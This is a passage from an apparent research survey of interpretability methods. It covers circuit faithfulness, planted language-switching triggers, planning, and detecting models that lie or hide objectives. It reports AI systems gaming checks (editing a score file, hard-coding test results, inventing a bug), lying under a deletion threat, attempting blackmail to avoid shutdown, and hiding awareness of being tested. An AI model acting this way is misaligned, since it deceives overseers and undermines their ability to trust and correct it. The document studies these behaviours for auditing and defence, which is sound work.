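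Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results on short English stories and then tested whether the small circuits matched the models they came from. Drori searched for a circuit that performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and found one with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Finding a small, accurate circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that circuit.

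Even circuits for real tasks could work differently from the model. One head in the full model attended strongly to the name to choose the pronoun. In the circuit, it attended equally to every token and still succeeded, because the search had kept only value channels that respond to names. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that was active on male names in the full model but had negative activations on female names in the circuit.

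The clearest failure was on new prompts. Drori used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". In every sentence used for the search, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, only the first method worked. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, but many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that were almost always wrong.

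Drori blames the search procedure, not weight-sparse training itself. He had also switched from replacing deleted parts with their average values to setting them to zero, because this produced smaller circuits, and he acknowledges that using averages might have been more faithful. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly object that training a single mask tests only what happens when everything outside the circuit is missing. A stronger test would restore different combinations of the deleted parts and check whether the circuit still gives the same answer.

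## Computation that spans many layers and tokens

Most of the circuits described so far explain how a model gets from a short prompt to its next token. The computation behind a behaviour can span many more layers and tokens, and a search that covers only some of them can miss part of the mechanism.

Within a single forward pass, a component's output stays in the residual stream until a later layer reads it, perhaps dozens of layers on. A search that stops at a middle layer shows what the model has computed so far, but not whether later layers will use it. A search that works back only a step or two from the output finds the components that wrote the answer and misses the earlier ones that determined what the answer would be.

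Information can also travel between tokens, but only through attention. A search that examines only the last token can detect information arriving there without showing where the model computed it. Attribution graphs follow information between tokens, but they usually hold the attention pattern fixed.

A model's longest computations run through the text it writes and then reads back. Each new token becomes input to the next pass, so a result that took every layer to compute is available again from the first layer. The model can therefore take many more sequential steps than it has layers. A circuit for one token shows how the model produced that token from the earlier text, but not how the model produced its own part of that text. If the model settled on its answer forty sentences earlier, the circuit for the final token may show only that the model copied it.

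### Following a planted trigger through 32 layers

Gaperon is a family of English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted harmless triggers in the models during pre-training. If an English prompt ends with a particular three-word Latin phrase, the model continues in French, and a different phrase switches it to German. Because researchers know the phrases and can easily measure the switch, they can try to trace the signal through the model from input to output.

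Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, did this for the French trigger in the 8B model. They ran prompts that contained the phrase, ran them again with random noise in place of the phrase's embeddings, and then restored one internal value at a time. They scored each restoration as

recovery = (LD restored − LD noisy) / (LD normal − LD noisy)

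where LD is the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words.

The phrase is nine tokens long, and attention heads in layers 3 to 7 (counting from zero) gather information about it at the last token. The strongest head recovered only about 3% of the effect, and the top ten, spread over four layers, together recovered 20–25%. A search with a 5% cutoff for individual effects would have missed all ten. The heads seem to assemble each word separately and then add up the results, because word order made little difference. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders, and about 70% of the time in the sixth, which reverses the phrase completely.

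The signal then crosses the middle layers without any single MLP adding to it. To see whether it resembled French there, Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, they classified the activations as English through most of the middle and late layers and as French only at the end. Yet the signal was present throughout, since replacing the residual stream at the last token with its value from the noisy run, at any layer, removed the switch to French. Later heads could have read the phrase again from its earlier tokens, but evidently they did not.

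Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that separates French from English. They have weaker evidence for this than for their finding that the probes missed the signal, because they found no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29 to compare the signal with.

The final MLP turns the signal into French words, and restoring that MLP alone recovered about 62% of the effect. A search working back from the output would find it easily, but the MLP also handles ordinary French, so finding it would not reveal that a trigger was involved.

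The start of the route is less certain than the end. Random noise often made the model produce gibberish instead of English, so the researchers repeated some tests, replacing the phrase with common English words instead. The results for later layers changed by only about 3 percentage points, but at layer 3, restoring the last token's residual stream recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words.

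### Shared heads and misleading detectors

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether the triggers work through separate circuits. They compared the ten attention heads that mattered most to each trigger with the ten that mattered most when the preceding text really was in French or German. In all three model sizes, the two lists shared three to six heads, whereas random lists would share almost none.

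The heads that stand out on both French lists for the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, long after the model has recognised the phrase. The overlap therefore suggests that the trigger uses ordinary machinery to produce French, but it doesn't suggest the same about detecting the phrase. The evidence that the trigger produces the language this way is stronger for German. Removing the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models. Tests by Kulumba and colleagues also pointed to attention layer 17, though its effect varied greatly between prompts.

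A part of a model can respond reliably to a trigger without controlling the behaviour that follows. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (*LLM Forensics*, 2026) trained dictionaries of features on the 1B and 8B models. Many features in the attention and MLP outputs identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the language switch. Features in the residual stream gave much more control. In the best runs at layer 15 of the 8B model, removing a selected set of them lowered the rate of French output by 79 percentage points. That dictionary was trained on text in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger. When triggers made up 0.02% of the text, as in the models' own training mixture, the best reduction was 38 points.

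### Scoring each token position separately

When Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, they recorded where in the sentence each head acts. Most automated searches instead add up a connection's effects over the whole prompt, then keep or delete the connection at every token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding effects across tokens causes the same two problems as averaging over prompts. A connection's effects at different tokens can cancel out, and a connection with a large effect at one token can rank below one with small effects at many.

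Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by ranking the connections in different ways. Preventing cancellation between positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. Ranking connections by their largest effect at any one position, instead of their total, changed 17.5%. Rankings from different samples of prompts differed by less than 4%, so chance doesn't explain the changes.

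The method extends edge attribution patching by scoring each connection separately at each token and adding connections between tokens. To score the connection from an earlier token to a head, it replaces only that token's key or value with the one from the altered prompt, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the slope as usual. Replacing a key changes where the head attends, so the method can detect tokens that matter because they attract or repel attention.

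Positions are easy to compare across prompts of the same length. When lengths vary, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can draft the labels and apply them. On three tasks in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, the resulting circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. Some of this difference comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each edge at every token. The method requires the spans to appear in the same order in every prompt, which rules out most free-form text.

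Accounting for token position makes the search much larger. Giving each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges a separate copy at each token of a 15-token prompt produces about 487,000 edges, not counting the connections between tokens. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the number of copies and roughly quadruples the number of connections between tokens.

### Planning a word before writing it

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku selected a word well before writing it. They asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended in "rabbit". An attribution graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. In this poem, intervening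 at any token other than the line break had no effect on the ending, so an experiment limited to the second line would have missed the token where the model selected the word.

The researchers then took 25 poems and injected features for a new final word at the same point. The model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the features may not capture every plan.

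Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that researchers have often used the word "planning" too loosely. A probe might predict the future output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, but continuing that sequence requires no plan. They set two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it. On the prompt "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and go on to write it. That would meet only the first condition, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

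Researchers tested the Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to choose the article based on a noun it has not yet written. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4B model sometimes chose "an" and the 8B model did so more often, but only the 14B model chose it on more than 80% of the prompts that required it.

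In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five on prompts where the model had failed made it more likely. Increasing the activations also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which seem to have an early version of the mechanism. Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because "a" is the default. Most of the effect disappeared when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so the noun features must work partly through later features that choose the article.

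This plan reaches only one word ahead, and the Qwen3 models showed little sign of planning whole lines of verse. The 14B model completed couplets with a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, it attended back to the end of the first to retrieve the rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with those for another, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did, so Hanna and Ameisen found no strong evidence of backward planning. In a few couplets, though, the larger models appeared to plan a short phrase such as "in the night".

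Planning improved with size within the Qwen3 family. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned further ahead, but it differs from the Qwen3 models in both training and size, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from size.

### Looking ahead in chess

Board games offer a stricter test, because researchers can calculate what a good plan would be. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The researchers switched off the engine's external search, so the network had to choose a move in one pass.

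They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle came with its best line of play: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. To make the altered boards for patching, they looked for small changes that strongly affected the main network's choice but barely affected the weaker one's. This kept the comparison from reflecting simple rules of thumb that both networks would share.

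Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time. By layer 10, the square where the player's second move would end had become unusually important. Patching it reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had altered.

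A head in layer 12 carries information from the destination of the player's second move to the destination of the first. Deleting the single attention weight between those two squares, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy. These results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead on difficult puzzles, but they don't show that it does so in every position.

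Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, later showed why a search of this network should continue to the last layer. They used a logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the output they would produce if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move appeared at a middle layer but the network finally chose another. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles, but late layers overrode it, usually to replace a sacrifice with a quieter move. When the researchers changed the network's activations as it ran to steer it away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who studied only the look-ahead mechanism could describe it correctly but would predict the wrong move in these puzzles.

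### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for longer plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning is useful because a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The agent learned by trial and error and had no built-in model of the game. It is a recurrent network that repeats the same computation several times before each action.

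Bush and colleagues required evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that the agent would store two directions for each square: the direction from which it would next enter the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Linear probes could read both from the agent's activations. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the plans the probes read became more accurate, as they would if the agent were still searching.

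To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent plan the long route. The agent took the long route in 90–99% of levels, depending on the layer they changed. The same method made it push a box the long way 56–81% of the time. Directions from untrained probes worked no more than 34% of the time on average. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which the agent seems to abandon a bad route for a better one.

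### Effects between sentences of written reasoning

Many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that analysing single passes is too fine-grained for such models, so they trace effects between sentences. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics questions. Its chains of reasoning averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

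One simple way to test how much a sentence matters is to interrupt the model before and after it and require an answer each time. By this measure, sentences that perform calculations matter most. But the test underrates early sentences. Suppose the model chooses a method in sentence 10 and always does the crucial calculation in sentence 80. If it is interrupted right after sentence 10, it can't yet give the answer, so the choice of method appears to have no effect.

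Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model continue. They generated 100 continuations from the start of each sentence and 100 from its end, then measured

importance = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

where KL is the KL divergence. They counted only replacement sentences with a different meaning, because a paraphrase would reveal little. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step now mattered more than calculations did.

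This test includes all indirect effects, even those that span a lot of text. To isolate direct effects, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions in each later sentence changed. The two methods agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things.

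*ReasoningFlow* (2026) gives more reason for caution about long-range links. It compared another model's attention-blocking scores with a map of which steps logically build on which others. The scores predicted the links in the map no better than choosing the nearest steps did, which suggests that distance accounts for much of the scores' apparent success. The mismatch does not prove that the scores are wrong about causes, because the map describes the structure of the text.

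None of these sentence-level methods identifies a circuit, but they can answer questions that a circuit for one token can't. In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits of four bits each would give 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the first bit is zero. If the model starts working towards 20 and ends with 19, a circuit for the final token might only show the model copying "19" from the line above. To explain why the model abandoned 20, a researcher first has to find the sentence where that change began.

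### Errors that pass through an agent's memory

Some AI agents store facts in an external memory, so one conversation can affect a later one. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that use a model in three separate operations: to extract facts from a conversation, to decide how to update the memory, and later to answer questions from the facts retrieved. In one example, a 0.6B model overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, a mistake that would become visible only when someone asked about the car.

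Mao and colleagues built attribution graphs for each operation and collected the features that recurred in them. To diagnose a wrong answer, they reran the final operation, removed each operation's features in turn, and blamed the operation whose features affected the answer most. In an 8B model, this matched the labelled cause in 76.2% of 193 failures, compared with 73.1% for a language model given the full record of the process. The difference of six cases is too small to show that their method is better. The labels were also imperfect, since some came from another language model, whose labels matched human ones 79–84% of the time.

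The method infers an error's source using only features from the last pass, so it doesn't trace the error from the pass where it arose to the pass where it caused harm. Doing so would require connecting separate circuits through the stored text.

### Obstacle or added cost

Researchers used patching, probes and steering to find the trigger circuit, the chess look-ahead and the Sokoban plans, despite their long reach. In the chess network, even one-at-a-time tests found the important square and head. But in all three cases, the researchers already knew a great deal about what to look for. Kulumba and colleagues knew the trigger phrase, Jenner and colleagues knew the best line of play, and Bush and colleagues correctly guessed how the agent would represent its plans. Without that knowledge, they would have had to search many more prompts, positions and possible concepts.

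The endpoint of a trace can be as hard to choose as its starting point. Hanna and Ameisen note that a hidden goal might influence a model's behaviour without producing any single revealing token to trace back from. They propose tracing back instead from a direction in the activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request, but few researchers have tried this.

Within a single pass, long reach has mainly made mechanisms harder to find. Text that a model writes and then reads back is a more serious difficulty. Resampling can detect an effect across thousands of tokens, but it needs about 14,400 continuations for an average chain of 144 sentences, and it produces only a list of influential sentences. Explaining one of those sentences still requires a circuit for the tokens in it, and further circuits for the later passes that read them. Researchers can therefore find where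 an important effect begins, but none of these studies connected such circuits across a whole chain of reasoning to show how the effect reaches the answer.

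## What has been found inside models that lie or pursue hidden goals

The circuits and attribution graphs described so far mostly explain harmless behaviour, such as adding two numbers or choosing a rhyme. Researchers have used similar methods on models that lie or conceal an objective, though they usually had to prompt or train the models to behave that way.

### What an experiment can test

A false answer is not necessarily a lie, because the model may not have the right answer. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, separate the two by asking the same questions with and without a reason to lie:

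P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

Here "lying intent" means the prompt tells the model to lie or gives it an incentive to. If a model names the right capital city 95% of the time when asked directly and 5% of the time when told to lie, its hallucination rate is 5% and its lying rate is 95%. Ignorance can't explain most of the false answers it gives when told to lie.

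*When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) uses a stricter definition for models that write out their reasoning. A false answer counts as strategic deception only if the written reasoning acknowledges the truth and the choice to depart from it, and explains how the false answer serves a goal. This definition excludes lies that the model doesn't write about in its reasoning.

Experimenters can also define goal pursuit by behaviour. They can check whether a model favours the same outcome in many situations where nobody asked for it, and whether it denies this when questioned. Neither check requires the model to have intentions in the human sense.

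Researchers have studied models that lie when instructed to, models that lie to gain an advantage, and models with hidden objectives that come from training. For a search, the main difference is whether the cause is in the prompt or in the weights. A researcher can remove an instruction or incentive from the prompt and compare the model's activations with and without it. Editing the prompt doesn't remove a trained-in objective, so the researcher needs another comparison, such as an earlier version of the model.

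### Twelve heads for lying on instruction

Huan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" Chat models receive a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's question and the start of the reply. When the researchers applied the logit lens to these tokens, they found wrong answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in the middle and late layers, before the model had written anything.

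They then disabled parts of the model on 200 examples. Zeroing the MLPs at the formatting tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth. They also blocked attention between particular tokens and found that information about the subject of the question reaches the formatting tokens around layer 10, and the instruction to lie reaches them around layers 11 and 12. The result reaches the last token before the reply around layer 13. The model did not use the formatting tokens this way when it answered truthfully.

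The researchers then used a greedy search to look for the attention heads whose removal reduced lying most. They tested the model on questions where it lied more than 90% of the time when told to and was wrong less than 10% of the time otherwise. Zeroing 12 of its 1,024 heads lowered its lying rate to its ordinary hallucination rate. In one example, they asked for a made-up answer about Jeff Bezos. The intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads removed it described the founder of Amazon.

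A component search can evidently find parts that a lie depends on, but it is less clear what those parts do. To lie on request, a model has to process the instruction and then produce something false. Removing the heads that carry the instruction would stop the lie just as well as removing the heads that construct it, because the model would then answer the question truthfully. Huan and colleagues report that their interventions preserved scores on standard benchmarks, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Removing the same heads while the model follows an unrelated instruction would help to show whether they are specific to lying.

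The heads may matter less when nobody has told the model to lie, but Huan and colleagues found that the ablation made the model more honest in some longer conversations. They also extracted a direction for lying from 200 pairs of prompts and used it to adjust the honesty of a simulated salesperson told to sell a product by any means.

### Features labelled as deception

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied lies that help a model win. They adapted a party game with secret roles and gave each model an invented record of play up to the sixth round. The model was the hidden leader of one side, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. A rule forbade lying, but nobody enforced it, and an honest answer would probably have lost the game.

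All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so the experiment shows that lying is widespread in this setting, but not how often each model lies. Models also lied when the researchers replaced the original political factions with snails and slugs.

The researchers then examined features from a public dictionary for Google's Gemma models. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and the model kept lying. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it worked for at least some concepts.

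Either the labels or the dictionary could be at fault. Automatic labels are usually based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so a feature labelled for its activity on stories about betrayal may play no part in producing a lie. Neuron 221 in BERT similarly appeared to have a different meaning in each dataset. The lie may not require a concept of deception, since the model is playing a character whose obvious move is to claim to be on the other side. Even a correctly labelled feature might not control the behaviour if other features also contributed to it, or if part of the mechanism was in the dictionary's unexplained error.

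DeLeeuw and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because unlabelled features did better in a second experiment. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. The features' average activations clearly separated cases where the model made the trade from those where it refused. However, the features that differed most concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation and trading. These features describe the subject of the text, and the experiment compared trading with refusing, not lying with telling the truth.

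A better test would be to train two classifiers to tell true answers from false ones in the same game, one using all the features and the other using the raw activations. If the classifier using the features could recognise the lies, the problem would be the labels. If only the classifier using the raw activations could, the problem would be the dictionary.

### One direction for lies under threat

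Wang, Zhang and Sun used raw activations to study QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. In their prompt, they gave the model a fact and warned the model that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth. The model then gave false answers to yes-or-no questions about such facts at least 60% of the time in every category they tested, including cities, animals and inventions.

For each layer, they used 400 statements and subtracted the activations on a neutral prompt from those on the threatening one. They took the direction that accounted for most of the variation in these differences, then scored new activations by how closely they lined up with it. They reported 89% accuracy in detecting deception, with the most consistent results in layers 39 to 50 of the model's 64.

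The accuracy is hard to interpret because the direction comes from comparing prompts with and without a threat. The test prompts either repeated the threat or told the model it could choose whether to lie, and it never lied when given the choice, so a detector could score well by detecting only the threat. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common and the model lied in response to 80% of the threats, flagging every threat as a lie would be right 90% of the time.

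The researchers' steering experiment is better evidence. When they added the direction at layers 39 to 55 on prompts that offered a free choice, the rate of lying rose from 0 to 40%, and another 8% of responses broke the required format or other constraints. The direction can therefore cause lies without a threat, but in the example they published, the model reasoned that the user wanted it to lie. The direction may have made the model treat a neutral sentence as an instruction, in which case the result is closer to lying on request than to strategic lying.

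### Auditing models with hidden objectives

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised the best-known search for an objective stored in a model's weights. They trained a model to believe that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Teams of auditors then tried to discover the objective, some with access only to the model's outputs and some with access to its internals.

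*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in an audit found the model's planted objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to inspecting active features, one of several techniques used. Another was to make the model write the user's next message, because a model that hides something as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else. The audit shows that people can find a planted objective, but with only four teams and several techniques, it can't show how much inspecting features contributed. The same people also couldn't repeat the search once they knew the answer.

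AuditBench addresses both problems by using an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They trained half the models on example conversations and the other half on invented documents describing the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

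| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model generating varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Of the tools in the table, only honesty steering needs access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped only under some conditions. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they lowered the agent's success rate by about 4 percentage points compared with conversation alone. Feature dictionaries and the logit lens helped little overall.

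Tools that read a model's internals clearly helped in some cases, though the averages don't show it. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when it discussed specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 investigations with conversation alone, 8 with features, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. But none of these tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the model write messages as a user, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

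Sometimes the tool supplied useful evidence that the agent failed to use. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the dictionary produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might do better, so the low scores do not show that the activations lacked the relevant information.

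### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. The lens gives a ranked list of words for any activation, so an auditor who can't guess what a model is hiding can use it without choosing a concept to look for.

The lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer and token affects the final layer at that token and later ones. This effect is a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues calculated it on 1,000 prompts and averaged the results to get one matrix for each layer:

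Jₗ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)], with t′ ≥ t

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and token t, and E is the average over prompts and over pairs of positions t and t′. To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and applies the model's usual last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ h))

where norm is the final normalisation and W is the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for every token. The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ leaves the activation unchanged. It works fairly well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, which represent information differently.

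Averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally inclines the model to say from its effect in one context. If a change along one direction raises the score of "fake" with a slope of 3 in one context and 1 in another, the average slope is 2, so "fake" may appear in the list. Opposite slopes would cancel, as opposite effects do in a circuit score averaged over prompts.

The words can reveal steps that the model never writes. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps often fail. *J-Space* (2026), an independent guide to the method, reports that in a larger test of swaps such as France for China, the model gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the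 researchers doubled the swap's strength.

### What the lens found in misaligned models

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model from the 2025 audit as it answered ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" At the start of the reply, "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the top 25 words. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, or in the misaligned model when they used the logit lens instead. But the listed words were mostly general terms such as "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor who did not already know the hidden objective might have overlooked "reward" and "bias".

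The other test model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its developers trained it first on invented documents about ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on coding problems, and finally with safety training. Gurnee and colleagues gave four versions of the model 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens's top ten. When they forced the reply to begin with "I", these words were common in the three versions that had been trained on the documents and almost absent in the one that had not.

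The words were already common before reinforcement learning, when the model had only read about cheating. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and safety training partly reduced them. The lens may therefore detect what a model has learned about how it is supposed to behave, as well as any active plan. That would still help an auditor, but it is weaker evidence that the lens detects intentions.

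The lens also produced relevant words in Claude models that nobody had trained to misbehave. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false values. In another test, it failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared when it made that decision, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word connected with deception. These are individual transcripts, so they don't show how often the same words appear when a model behaves honestly.

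### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model may behave well because it recognises a safety test. Gurnee and colleagues examined this with a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, but it also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

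The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Recognising the test had apparently suppressed some harmful behaviour, but the model still refused in most of the remaining runs, often on ethical grounds.

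The main uncertainty is what else the researchers removed, since directions for "fake", "false" and "sham" may help a model judge dishonesty as well as recognise an invented scenario. However, the model's written reasoning changed as expected, from calling the situation a test to treating the shutdown as real, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

Detecting test awareness that a model does not mention may be harder. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example of why this matters. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, while Opus 4.5 did so in 11.0%.

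Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict which answers would contain the symbol, using ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. They built all of these tools from the original model so that the tools contained no information about the symbol's new meaning. None of them predicted the symbol reliably.

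The symbol is an imperfect label and probably misses some of the awareness that the tools are meant to find. It appeared on over 99% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and telling the model that it was being tested raised the rate on harmful requests from 5% to 94%. But on scenarios about agents with conflicting goals, such as the blackmail test, the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of runs, even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. Before the training, the model had mentioned the possibility of a test in 13.5% of such runs.

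The lens measures what a model is disposed to say, so the training itself may also have made the task harder. Gurnee and colleagues changed what the lens finds by training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Words such as "honestly" then became more common in the lens even without an interruption, and the model's score for dishonest progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the directions for those words, the score rose to 0.22. Training a model not to mention tests could have the opposite effect and remove the words an auditor is looking for.

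### What the lens leaves out

Like gradient scores for circuits, the lens can misjudge a mechanism that responds only to a large change. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that averaging also makes the lens favour directions along which small changes grow consistently, and they confirm this in a toy transformer. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* proposes building the lens only from the pairs of positions with the largest effects and treating the rest as noise. That might make the lists easier to read, but it could discard weak effects between distant parts of a text.

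Each lens direction corresponds to one token, so a concept without a one-token name may appear in pieces or not at all. "Prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, appears as two separate words. The lens also lists words without grammar, so a researcher could tell only from the surrounding text that "fake" referred to an invented scenario in the blackmail test and to the model's own fabrication in the search for a bug. The lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model and, as Barez and colleagues note, collapse towards the next output in the last few layers.

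Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activations that a small number of lens directions can reproduce. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but it strongly influenced what the model could report. When they asked the model to think of something and name it, replacing only the J-space part of the concept brought the new answer into the top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced only the rest.

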